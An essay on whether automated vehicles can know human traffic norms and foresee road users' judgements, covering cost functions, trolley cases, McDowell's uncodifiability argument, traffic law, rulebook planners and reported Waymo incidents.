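# Whether an automated vehicle can know human ethical norms and predict how other road users will judge it

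## How an automated vehicle chooses, and what knowing a norm could mean

An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, at least within stated conditions such as a particular city or decent weather. It moves among people who constantly judge each other's driving. They think a driver should stop for someone at a crossing, give cyclists enough room, and let buses pull out. These are norms, or standards by which people approve or disapprove of conduct. Road users are all the people in or near traffic whom the vehicle's conduct can affect, including its own passengers. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a machine can know such norms and how well it can predict what road users will think of its driving.

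Automated vehicles are already in service. At the end of 2026, Alphabet's Waymo runs 4,000 of them across 15 US cities (The Straits Times, *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*). Tesla serves riders only in Texas and Florida (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*, 2026). Chinese companies run driverless taxis only in designated areas, and one of them, Baidu's Apollo Go, also operates in Dubai (Global Times, *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*). London's robotaxis still have a human safety driver on board (LBC, *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*).

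### From sensors to a choice of path

Driving software usually does three jobs, over and over, many times a second.

An automated vehicle first collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). A detection system then turns the data into objects, such as a cyclist, a van, or a piece of litter that needs no braking. Engineers train this system rather than writing it line by line. They give a learning algorithm a large set of examples with the desired outputs marked, and hope that what it learns carries over to new inputs. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, by the philosophers Basl and Behrends, compares the process to training a dog. A trainer can't wire a dog's brain to respond to "sit", so the trainer sets up situations in which the dog sits, and rewards it.

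The prediction system estimates where each of those objects will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. For example, a cyclist will most likely stay on her current path, but she may swerve around a drain.

Then the planner, the part of the software that compares possible paths and picks one, draws up candidates for the vehicle itself. It scores each with a cost function, a formula in which lower is better. In its simplest form the formula is a weighted sum:

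cost of a path = (w₁ × danger) + (w₂ × delay) + (w₃ × rule-breaking)

The w's are the weights, and choosing how much danger they allow the vehicle to accept to avoid a given delay is a moral question, even if no one describes it that way.

### A cyclist on a narrow road

Suppose an automated vehicle with one passenger comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road. A solid line runs down the centre, and the law in this country forbids drivers from crossing it to overtake, though some countries make an exception for slow cyclists. The vehicle can't pass her with a proper gap without crossing the line. A queue has formed behind, and a car is coming the other way, still some distance off.

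- The cyclist wants room, and no car sitting on her back wheel. If anything goes wrong she has by far the most to lose.
- The passenger wants to get there, preferably without a fright.
- The driver behind wants the vehicle to get on with it. He may not even see the cyclist, in which case the wait looks like a software fault.
- The oncoming driver wants his lane to himself, or at least no reason to brake.
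- The law forbids crossing the line, and in many places it also sets a minimum gap for passing a cyclist.

No path gives everyone what they want. The vehicle can stay behind the cyclist, squeeze past her inside the lane, or cross the line and pass wide before the oncoming car arrives. Here are the three paths with invented scores from 0 to 10, and the total penalty for each under three sets of weights (in the order danger, delay, line-crossing).

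| Path | Danger | Delay | Line-crossing | Weights 5, 1, 3 | Weights 5, 3, 1 | Weights 1, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 23 | 19 |
| Squeeze past | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Cross the line | 2 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 32 |

The vehicle waits with the first set of weights, crosses the line with the second, and squeezes past with the third. Only the weights change between these cases, while the road, the sensors and the predictions stay the same.

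The choice of columns also builds in values. "Danger" in this table adds the risk to the cyclist and the risk to the oncoming driver into one number, as if it made no difference who bears it. Real cost functions have the same problem. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels* (2022) describes a steering controller that converts the crumpling of the vehicle's body and the speed at which it would strike a pedestrian into a common "utility cost", and can then pick the lowest-cost path. That path led to the least severe injuries in every scenario the researchers considered, but somebody still had to decide how much crumpling equals how much impact speed. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019) lists defining the cost function, along with slow and inaccurate perception, among the technical difficulties of any vehicle meant to minimise expected harm.

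Some developers train a network on recorded human driving, so no engineer sets a weight for delay. The network still trades delay against danger at some rate, which it learns from the drivers in the recordings. Whoever chooses the recordings is therefore still choosing the network's values, but with less idea of what they are. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford's automotive research centre, gives an example in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*. Researchers in Portland found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. A network that copied those drivers faithfully would treat black pedestrians the same way.

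### Law, custom and morality

A norm on the road may be a law, a custom or a moral requirement. Often it is all three, as with stopping at a red light, but exceptions are common enough to matter.

Law and custom conflict wherever traffic usually runs a little above the speed limit. A driver who keeps exactly to the limit in the fast lane breaks no law, but the drivers behind flash their headlights.

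Custom and morality conflict when taxis stop in a cycle lane to let passengers out. In some cities other drivers see nothing wrong with this, but a cyclist who has to swerve into moving traffic has a fair complaint even if every driver in the city disagrees.

Law and morality can conflict. If someone driving a badly bleeding friend to hospital reaches a red light at a plainly empty junction, the law requires them to wait, but most people would think it wrong to wait.

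Law, custom and morality give different guidance on the narrow road, so saying that a vehicle "follows the norms" doesn't specify what it will do. The law requires it to stay behind the cyclist. Local custom may well be to cross the line briefly when the road is clear, and cyclists sometimes wave drivers through. What morality requires is harder to determine, but it surely depends more on the risk to the cyclist and the oncoming driver than on the line. It might permit crossing the line with plenty of room, but it rules out squeezing past the cyclist, even though that is the only way to overtake without crossing.

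### What it could mean to know a norm

"Does the car know it should give cyclists room?" can be any of three questions.

The question may be about descriptive knowledge, which is knowing which norms people hold. A vehicle could have this knowledge without sharing the norms, as a visiting anthropologist can. It could correctly represent that drivers in a particular valley tolerate half a minute behind a bicycle, and that cyclists there hate a close pass more than a car behind them. Surveys can show whether such a representation is correct. Traffic recordings are a poorer guide because people do things they would not defend. The Portland drivers, for example, made black pedestrians wait longer, but presumably few of them believed that black pedestrians ought to wait longer.

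The question may instead be about normative knowledge, which is knowledge of what conduct is in fact right. Suppose every driver in the valley were happy to pass cyclists with a hand's breadth to spare, and the cyclists had given up complaining. A vehicle with perfect descriptive knowledge would represent these attitudes accurately, but the close pass would still be wrong. The vehicle could not learn this from more data about local opinion, because the question is whether local opinion is right. Some philosophers argue that no machine could have normative knowledge at all.

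On the most modest reading, a vehicle knows a norm if it reliably does what the norm requires. It may leave cyclists a metre and a half every time because its cost function penalises passing any closer. The software need not represent why the gap matters. This behaviour is what matters to the cyclist as the vehicle passes, and testers can measure it over enough miles. But the vehicle may behave badly in situations it was not trained for. For example, it may give a nervous horse the same metre and a half, when anyone who understood the reason for the gap would leave more.

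A person can have any of these without the others. Many drivers know they should hang back and squeeze past anyway. People who argue about whether automated vehicles "understand" the rules of the road are often using the word in different senses. When a company points to its safety record and a critic replies that a safety record is not comprehension, both may be right.

### Foreseeing a verdict

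Knowing a norm, in whatever sense, is also different from foreseeing how a particular observer will judge a particular act. Suppose the vehicle crosses the line and passes the cyclist with two metres to spare and the oncoming car far away. The driver behind approves. The oncoming driver is alarmed, because he sees a car on his side of the road and cannot tell how carefully its planner has worked out the distance. The passenger looks up from her phone partway through the pass and is alarmed too. They may all hold the same norm about overtaking and still reach different verdicts, because they saw different things and faced different risks. Some may also hold a machine to a standard they would not apply to a person.

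To predict how other road users will judge it, a vehicle needs a model of the observer as well as a model of the norm. The prediction alone does not determine what the vehicle should do. A vehicle may be right to wait behind a cyclist even when it can predict with near certainty that the driver behind will be annoyed.

People also sometimes fail to predict how others will judge them. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive announced that the company's cars would put their passengers' lives ahead of other road users' in a deadly dilemma. The company retracted the statement a week later, after a public outcry, according to *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?*, a post on the transport blog Freewheeling. People at Mercedes-Benz presumably knew that the public values pedestrians' lives, but they failed to foresee how it would react to that statement from a company executive.

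### Why the debate moved from crashes to ordinary driving

The Mercedes-Benz episode dates from a period when discussion of the subject was mostly about crashes and was modeled on the trolley case, a thought experiment that Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Most people would divert it, but most would refuse to push a large man off a bridge to stop it, although that would also kill one person to save five. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is how to explain that difference.

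Writers on automated vehicles borrowed the trolley cases but mostly did not address the philosophical problem those cases were meant to raise. In one example, a person appears in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can either hit her or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Basl and Behrends use "Trolley Optimism" for the view that one can reach a verdict on such a case and then program the vehicle to match. The Moral Machine, a website that collected the public's verdicts on such crashes, made this approach famous.

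Himmelreich arrived at Stanford expecting to work on these questions, but the engineers spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk, which he had thought was easy. He came to believe that the engineers were asking the better question, and he has four objections to putting trolley cases at the centre of the subject.

The cases assume that a crash is unavoidable and that the vehicle still controls who gets hurt. Himmelreich says these assumptions might be inconsistent, depending on how vehicles actually fail. If the vehicle's systems have failed, it probably has no control. If they work and it is going slowly, it has a choice, but the harms are unequal, because the pedestrian might die where the passenger would only be injured. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, the vehicle probably can't steer much.

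He also objects that trolley cases suit one style of engineering, in which a programmer writes a principle for the software to apply. Much of the software now learns from examples, and trolley cases don't help engineers choose those examples.

His third complaint is that trolley cases call for the wrong kind of answer. In a trolley case, one person judges what is right. But people disagree deeply about what is right and will go on sharing the roads, so they face the political problem of finding an arrangement they can all accept.

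Finally, he doubts that the verdicts are good evidence. A small change in the case can reverse them. They also depend on treating outcomes as certain, when a real vehicle has only probabilities, and on intuitions about situations nobody has been in.

Basl and Behrends point out that a philosopher can write a trolley case in which the switch works 80 per cent of the time, which somewhat weakens the objection about certainty. The objection about learning seems to me the best of the four, and their own argument strengthens it. They imagine two programmers who agree that the vehicle should save as many lives as possible but disagree about how much of the training data should consist of unavoidable crashes. More crash data might teach the vehicle to hit the smaller group, but it might also make the vehicle worse at everything else, so that it crashes more often. Because they want to save the most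 lives, the programmers could reasonably decide to include no crash data at all, and end up with a vehicle that hits five people instead of one in some freak situation. A correct verdict on the trolley case would not show that their decision was wrong.

Himmelreich wants people to look instead at crosswalks, left turns and busy junctions. He gives two reasons why these are harder for an automated vehicle than for a person. The first is specificity. A human driver who is unsure about a pedestrian slows down without having to say by how much, but software needs a number, and the right number depends on whether a car is close behind and how likely people are to be walking there at that hour. The second is scale. One person's habits at crosswalks have little effect, but a software setting applies to every vehicle that runs it. As he puts it in Smithsonian magazine, "Algorithms become policy."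 Small biases then become large ones. For instance, American courts tie damages to the income that a victim's dependants have lost, so a manufacturer that wants to even out its legal exposure has a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

The usual reply is that rare things happen if people drive enough. In *Freewheeling*'s example, drivers worldwide cover perhaps 12 trillion miles a year, so a dilemma that came up once in 12 billion miles would still come up about a thousand times a year. The rate is made up for illustration, but the point is sound, and it refutes a common argument from the industry. The Google engineer Andrew Chatham has said that the company's cars never had to choose between a stroller and a grandmother, but they probably hadn't driven far enough to face that choice. Waymo's cars had driven 173 million autonomous miles by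 February 2026, according to Chivers (2026), in *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion*. At one dilemma per 12 billion miles, the chance that they had met even one is about one in seventy.

Himmelreich accepts that rare cases will turn up in the long run and that the vehicle will do something when they do, so none of his four objections rests on rarity. The reply shows that trolley cases deserve some attention, but not that they deserve most of it, and the trouble that vehicles have actually run into suggests they don't. California barred Waymo from its motorways in November 2026 because, LBC reports, its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones.

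Ordinary driving also involves choosing who bears the harm, which is what made trolley cases gripping. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that automated vehicles distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that a simple rule such as "hit the brakes" does not avoid this. On the narrow road, the more room the vehicle gives the cyclist, the closer it comes to the oncoming car. If it brakes and stays behind her, it shifts some of the risk to the queue, where the driver at the back may lose patience and try to overtake everyone at once.

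## Whether traffic norms can be written down as rules

On the narrow road, law, custom and morality conflict. A developer might hope to resolve the conflict by writing rules for every case, such as staying behind the line unless the road is clear, or leaving the cyclist a metre and a half unless she waves the car through. Philosophers call a body of norms codifiable if a finite set of stated rules captures it. If the norms of the road are codifiable, giving them to a vehicle is mostly a matter of writing them all down, which would take a long time. If they aren't, some philosophers would conclude that no vehicle can judge a traffic situation morally, however good its engineers are.

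### The argument from uncodifiability

The argument goes back to John McDowell's essay "Virtue and Reason" (1979). McDowell followed Aristotle in thinking that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He argued that however subtly someone drafts a moral code, applying it mechanically will eventually seem wrong in some case. For example, "Leave cyclists a metre and a half" is usually a good rule, but it gives too little room to a wobbling six-year-old. The developer can add a clause for children, but the rule will still give too little room to an adult riding in a gale or carrying a ladder on her shoulder.

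*Can Machines Act Ethically?* (2025), a chapter in a collection on Wittgenstein and artificial intelligence, sets out a worry about the view that ethical norms can't be fully written down as rules. A rational person behaves consistently, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without following some general rule, even an unspoken one. McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher shows a pupil how to add two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues 1,004, 1,008, and insists that he is still doing the same thing. The teacher can explain the rule with another rule, but the pupil could misread that too. Explanations eventually run out, and people then rely on a shared sense of what counts as carrying on in the same way.

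McDowell thinks a morally competent person can act consistently without a rule that covers every case. An experienced driver does this when she gives extra room to a child, a cyclist in a gale and a nervous horse. If asked, she might offer a rule such as "give more room to anything that may swerve", but she would drop it the first time it led to a silly result.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned this into an argument about machines in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons. In outline:

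1. No finite set of rules captures moral judgement.
2. A machine can only follow a finite set of rules.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

They meant this to hold for all future machines as well as today's, and they raised another objection about whether a machine could act for the right reasons. They argued mostly for the claim about morality and thought the claim about machines was fairly obvious.

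The main evidence that morality cannot be codified is that everyone who has tried to write a complete code has failed, but a better code than those written so far might still exist. Any set of driving norms can also be codified in a trivial sense. A vehicle's sensors deliver a finite amount of data, so its software can distinguish only finitely many situations, and a large enough table could list the right response to each. But someone would have to judge every case before writing the table, so it would only record moral judgements that people had already made. An even more trivial code is the single rule "drive as a good driver would". It may well have no exceptions, but only someone who already knows what good driving is can apply it.

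For an engineer, the relevant version of McDowell's claim is that nobody can write a manageable set of rules that someone without moral judgement could apply correctly. That is plausible for morality as a whole, but traffic is narrower and more orderly, and people designed many of its norms so that strangers could coordinate at speed. If any part of ethics can be written down as rules, traffic norms probably can.

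The usual reply to the claim about machines is that a trained network follows no stated rule. Engineers don't tell it how much room to leave a horse. They give it examples and a procedure for learning from them, much as the dog trainer in Basl and Behrends's example provides situations and biscuits. The rejoinder is that a trained network is still a finite program. It consists of a long list of numbers and a fixed sequence of arithmetic that turns sensor data into steering, and someone could write all of it down. If no finite set of rules captures moral judgement, then the network doesn't capture it either.

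The rejoinder is right about networks, but it switches between two meanings of "rule". McDowell's rules are principles that a person could state and apply, such as "give horses more room than bicycles", whereas the network's rules are millions of multiplications, none of which is about horses. McDowell's cases suggest that nobody can write down adequate principles, but they don't show that no finite mechanism could respond well to the cases. A human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, is a finite mechanism that can do so. Perhaps brains do something that no computer could, and Purves and colleagues mention consciousness and practical wisdom as candidates, but that argument doesn't depend on whether norms can be written down as principles.

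The argument therefore doesn't show that a machine can't make moral judgments, but learning from examples has practical problems. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) lists three. Crashes are rare, so no set of recordings covers all the situations that matter most. The vehicle doesn't learn the reasons for the conduct it copies, so it has no principles to apply in a new situation. It also can't explain its decisions to a court. The point about new situations seems too strong, since a network trained on enough examples of bicycles and horses might handle a mobility scooter well. But nobody can confirm that by inspecting the network, so a developer who relies on it is only hoping it will work.

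*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* accepts much of this and recommends more training, until vehicles behave as if they were virtuous drivers. Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. The proposal doesn't require vehicles to actually be virtuous, since that would set the bar too high. It matters most for end-to-end models, in which a single system goes from sensor data to a driving decision and learns largely by imitating recorded drivers. Those drivers are not especially virtuous, as the experience of the pedestrians in Portland shows. Somebody would have to pick out the good ones, and if McDowell is right, they would have to use judgement because no checklist would be enough.

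### What traffic law leaves to judgement

The law is the part of road ethics that people have already written down. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken searched Dutch traffic law for the features that usually make attempts to put law into software fail.

Much of what he found is encouraging, because the rules would be easy to program. They are mostly concrete, few in number and seldom change, and they include an order of priority. Temporary signs take priority over permanent signs, and signs take priority over general rules. Traffic lights override signs about giving way. If speed limits conflict, the lowest applies. The instructions of an authorised official override both signs and rules.

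Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act would take longer to write as precise rules. It forbids behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes traffic. Prakken points out that the article covers dangerous conduct that no specific rule mentions, and also makes an implicit exception to every specific rule whenever obeying that rule would cause danger or an obstruction.

Some of the specific rules are vague as well. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which can't mean as far right as the car can physically go. They must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to stop reasonably. They must give way to people who move with difficulty, and most adults can recognize such a person without being able to define one. Lawyers call a term open-textured when it has clear cases but also borderline cases that its wording doesn't settle.

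Police in California stopped one of Google's early self-driving cars when it was driving at 24 mph with a long queue behind it. Google had capped its cars at 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, for safety. The car had kept to every numerical limit, but state law also forbids driving so slowly as to impede the "normal and reasonable" movement of traffic.

Prakken thinks that an automated vehicle should treat legal rules as one factor among several, and that convention or common sense sometimes overrides them. He gives two examples of illegal driving that most people accept. One is going slightly over the speed limit in a queue of cars that are all doing the same, and the other is changing lanes where that is prohibited to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming.

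The central standard in British driving law is open-textured. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive dangerously if their driving "falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver" and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Driving that merely falls below the standard is careless. Driving lacks "reasonable consideration" for others only if it inconveniences them.

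The Act doesn't list what competent and careful drivers do. A court has to ask what people expect of a driver, so programmers who want a vehicle to comply need descriptive knowledge of those expectations. They can't get it by counting what drivers do, because people know that some drivers will look at their phones but don't think a careful driver should. Engineers can quantify part of the standard by measuring the vehicle against a reference driver, which is a model of a careful and competent human, but someone still has to decide how careful that human is.

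These expectations may also change once automated vehicles arrive. Human drivers sometimes edge through a red light to let an ambulance past. But if people come to rely on automated vehicles always stopping at red, Reed and colleagues suggest, one that does anything else is arguably driving without reasonable consideration, because others were entitled to expect it to stop. They cite Noah Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall thinks the way the vehicles stop at junctions probably contributed, which would mean that lawful stops were surprising the drivers behind.

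Enforcement follows unwritten norms too. Police rarely charge drivers who drift slightly over the speed limit, and usually nobody notices. An automated vehicle records its speed continuously, including every breach, so the authorities would have to decide whether to prosecute them all. A developer who writes "never exceed the limit" encodes the statute but leaves out the tolerance, which is also part of the norm drivers live under.

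### Speeding and mounting the pavement

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law and recommends reforms, asked whether an automated vehicle should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. It received 178 responses from manufacturers, police forces, charities, law firms and individuals. Reed and colleagues reviewed the organisations' published answers and informally asked experts they knew.

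Some respondents would never let an automated vehicle speed. They argued that any tolerance would become the new limit, that tolerances are a relic of inaccurate speedometers, and that a driver who needs to speed to finish a manoeuvre should not have started it. Others could imagine exceptions. A vehicle halfway through an overtake might have to exceed the limit to avoid an oncoming car. Where the limit drops, slowing smoothly might be safer than braking hard at the sign. Some wanted vehicles to match the surrounding traffic so that frustrated drivers would not try to overtake them. One proposal capped the time above the limit at 5 or 10 seconds. No respondent supported going markedly faster than the limit, or speeding just because a passenger asked.

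The advice not to start the manoeuvre is sound but insufficient, because the oncoming driver may accelerate after the vehicle has pulled out. The planner then needs a rule for a position that a perfect driver would have avoided.

The law against driving on the pavement already has a written exception. Section 34 of the Road Traffic Act makes it an offence to drive on a footpath, but drivers cannot be convicted if they prove they did it to save life, put out a fire or meet "any other like emergency". Courts have rarely had to decide what else counts. Most respondents would let a vehicle mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through, although the Highway Code, the official guide for British road users, tells drivers to avoid this. About a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. A minority would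 never allow it, because a small child or a blind pedestrian may not be able to get out of the way. A car that creeps past people at a pavement café may also frighten them, even if it is certain to miss them.

These answers come from people and organisations who chose to respond, some with vehicles to sell, so they don't show which policy is safest. They do show two obstacles to writing the rules. The first is that people disagree about which rule to adopt, even when the options are as easy to program as "never speed" and "speed for at most ten seconds to complete an overtake". The second is wording such as "any other like emergency", which would be hard to program even if everyone in Britain agreed with it. Reed and colleagues want legislators to enact an "ethical goal function", a publicly agreed formula for scoring conduct, but people who disagree about the rule will presumably disagree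 about the formula.

### Rules in an order of priority

In most of these examples, one rule gives way to something more important. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) at nuTonomy, an automated vehicle developer, show how to write this down in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They use a "rulebook", their term for a set of rules with an order of priority.

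Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number for how badly it violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A rule about a 45 km/h limit could multiply the time spent above the limit by the size of the excess. A rule against hurting people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Censi and colleagues use numbers because they expect vehicles to break rules sometimes. A rule that records only whether a collision happens gives the vehicle no reason to brake before a collision it can't avoid.

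The planner treats path x as at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less. In symbols, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y) there must be a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). For instance, suppose a vehicle comes upon an obstacle too late to stop, and the only clear path crosses a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the vehicle crosses.

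With a weighted cost function, a large enough saving in time can outweigh any amount of danger. A strict ranking of rules prevents this because better scores on lower rules can't make up for a worse score on a higher one. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats the weighted sum as a special case of a rulebook, in which all the rules have the same rank.

In the narrow-road example, the invented danger scores were 1 for staying behind the cyclist, 2 for crossing the line and 8 for squeezing past. If the rules are strictly ranked, with danger first, crossing the line second and delay third, the vehicle stays behind the cyclist because that option has the lowest danger score. The other two rules don't affect the choice, so swapping them makes no difference. The vehicle would follow the cyclist for twenty miles to avoid a trivial extra risk. Two paths almost never carry exactly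 the same danger, so in a strict order the top rule tends to determine the choice by itself.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule a threshold. Risk below the threshold counts as zero, and only the excess counts as a violation:

violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of 2 for danger, and none for the other rules, the scores become:

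| Path | Danger above the threshold | Line-crossing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Squeeze past | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Danger now rules out squeezing past the cyclist but doesn't decide between staying behind and crossing the line. The vehicle stays behind if avoiding the line ranks next, and crosses if avoiding delay does. A regulator could also leave the line and delay unranked, in which case the developer may choose either path, since both are still better than squeezing past. This is a fair account of what morality seemed to require on the narrow road, but it depends mostly on the threshold, which somebody had to pick.

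The planner also needs a way to measure risk when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose crossing the line has a 99 per cent chance of a danger score of 1, and a 1 per cent chance of a score of 101 because the oncoming car is much faster than it looks. The average score is 2, which just meets the threshold, but the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is 11, and the worst outcome is 101. If the rule against delay ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the planner crosses only if it measures risk by the plain average. Wongpiromsarn lets the designer choose a measure and a threshold separately for each rule.

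In return, the designer gets a decision that people can check. Wongpiromsarn proves that the method never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She also proves that any path that does better than the chosen one on one rule does worse on another rule that is not lower in priority. If the driver behind complains about the wait, the developer can tell him exactly which rule held the vehicle back, but nobody can do that with a trained network.

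But rulebooks don't solve McDowell's problem, because the order of priority has exceptions of its own. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driving software, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which reaching its destination may take priority over staying on the right side of the road. *ScenicRules* therefore allows different rulebooks for different scenarios, and something has to recognise which scenario the vehicle is in. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes systems that attach layers of exceptions to a base rule. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception permits crossing to get round a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". A slow cyclist is not a stalled vehicle, so the narrow road needs another exception. The phrase "with caution" is also about as open-textured as any in Dutch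 law.

A priority order can also have flaws that appear only in cases its designers didn't consider. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, the vehicle must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming car. They rank avoiding collisions that would be the vehicle's fault above avoiding collisions that someone else causes, so it stays in its lane. If the object were a pedestrian who had stepped out unlawfully, the same order could have the vehicle hit the pedestrian to avoid scraping the other car. Censi and colleagues say their examples are simplified, and a rule about human injury placed above both would prevent this, but the designers would have to anticipate such a case to add the rule.

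They also suggest learning some details from local data, such as the minimum clearance from an obstacle, so that the vehicle fits the local driving culture while safety rules still take priority. That seems sensible for a parked van, but clearance from a cyclist is itself a safety matter. A vehicle that learned it in a city where drivers pass cyclists too closely would do the same.

The rules about consideration for others are also the hardest to write. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a research planner whose driving is scored against 25 rules. The rule against hitting other vehicles uses an exact distance. The rule for giving way is a rough test of proximity and speed, and the rules for turn signals and lane choice are placeholders that no path can violate.

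### Recognising that a rule applies

A well-written rule works only if the software detects that it applies. "Obey police officers" is short and has few exceptions, but to follow it, a vehicle must detect when an officer is giving an order. An automated vehicle that breaks a norm may have no rule for the situation, may have missed the cue, or may have put another rule first. Waymo's record in 2025 and 2026 probably includes all three, though the cause of a given incident isn't always clear.

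On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, a routine procedure for slowing traffic, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that officers could clear debris. A driverless Waymo reached the line of cars and tried to get round it. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the car edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates before a cruiser swerves into the gap. The Waymo then stayed back with the other cars, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

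The most likely explanation is that the software missed a cue. A human driver understands, without a sign, that a row of patrol cars holding up traffic on a motorway must not be passed. Software that detects the patrol cars only as slow vehicles with a space between them would not apply its rule about police. But the video doesn't rule out a missing rule, since the developers may never have programmed the software to handle traffic breaks, and a car might hesitate in either case.

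American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so that children can cross. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles that could fail to do this properly. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before it had switched off its lights or pulled in its arm. Since the vehicles were stopping, they must have had the rule and detected the bus, but they failed to keep waiting. The report also mentions features that keep Waymo's vehicles from impeding priority vehicles. If those features made the cars move again, the fault was that the software ranked staying out of the way above waiting for children.

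In an earlier incident, in September 2025, a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called this an "edge case". Such encounters may be rare relative to miles driven, but American learner drivers are taught the rule about stopped school buses, and the buses are out every school day.

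In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars entered construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other motorway hazards, didn't recognise that they were entering a construction zone, or both. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one car did so in the Phoenix area on 11 April, that there were five more entries there on 19 April, and that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The wrong priority resembles Censi and colleagues' first example, which ranks avoiding a collision above staying behind a painted line. That ranking is surely right, but a vehicle that ranks avoiding every possible hazard above staying out of a coned-off lane may escape a small risk by driving at speed towards road workers.

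There is less evidence about emergency vehicles. Baron reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly blocked first responders in San Francisco, angering emergency officials, but gives no count or details about the causes. One ride in May 2026 is better documented, though mostly by its passenger. Elliot Slade told reporters that his Waymo drove through cones into a construction zone and sped up. Police chased it, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and it eventually left the motorway for a residential street. Pulling over for a police siren is one of the plainest rules of the road, so it seems unlikely that the software lacked that rule. It may have failed to detect the siren, or detected it and found nowhere acceptable to stop, but a passenger couldn't tell which.

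The closest example of a missing rule comes from Los Angeles, where a Waymo drove slowly through an arrest in late 2025. Police had stopped a suspect after chasing a stolen vehicle, and he was lying on the ground. According to Newser's *Waymo Robotaxi Rolls Into LAPD Felony Arrest in LA*, police cars partly blocked the street, and the Waymo turned into a lane where other traffic was still moving. Officers had not yet closed the junction, and Waymo said the car was near the scene for no more than 15 seconds. Nothing in these reports suggests that it broke a traffic law. Most people would still have gone another way, even though no one had taught them to keep clear of an arrest at gunpoint.

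### Testing for common sense

People call this common sense, and the state assumes that learner drivers have it. A learner shows an examiner that she can park and turn right, and the state trusts her to work out what to do at an arrest. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, argue that automated vehicles aren't given the same trust and probably shouldn't be. They propose testing for common sense directly. A vehicle's driving should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable (SPRUCE).

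The proposal avoids part of the problem of writing norms down as rules, because the vehicle has to satisfy people's judgement. An examiner doesn't need a complete set of rules to see that a vehicle has passed a child too fast. De Freitas and colleagues also doubt that human driving is always the right model, or that training data alone will be enough.

But "reasonable" is open-textured, which also caused problems in the Road Traffic Act, and the criteria can conflict. On the narrow road, waiting behind the cyclist is predictable, but after several minutes with a clear view ahead it may no longer be reasonable. Examiners would have to agree on how to mark that. Reed and colleagues support much of the proposal but think common sense in this area can only come from government-led public deliberation that settles beforehand what counts as good and bad driving.

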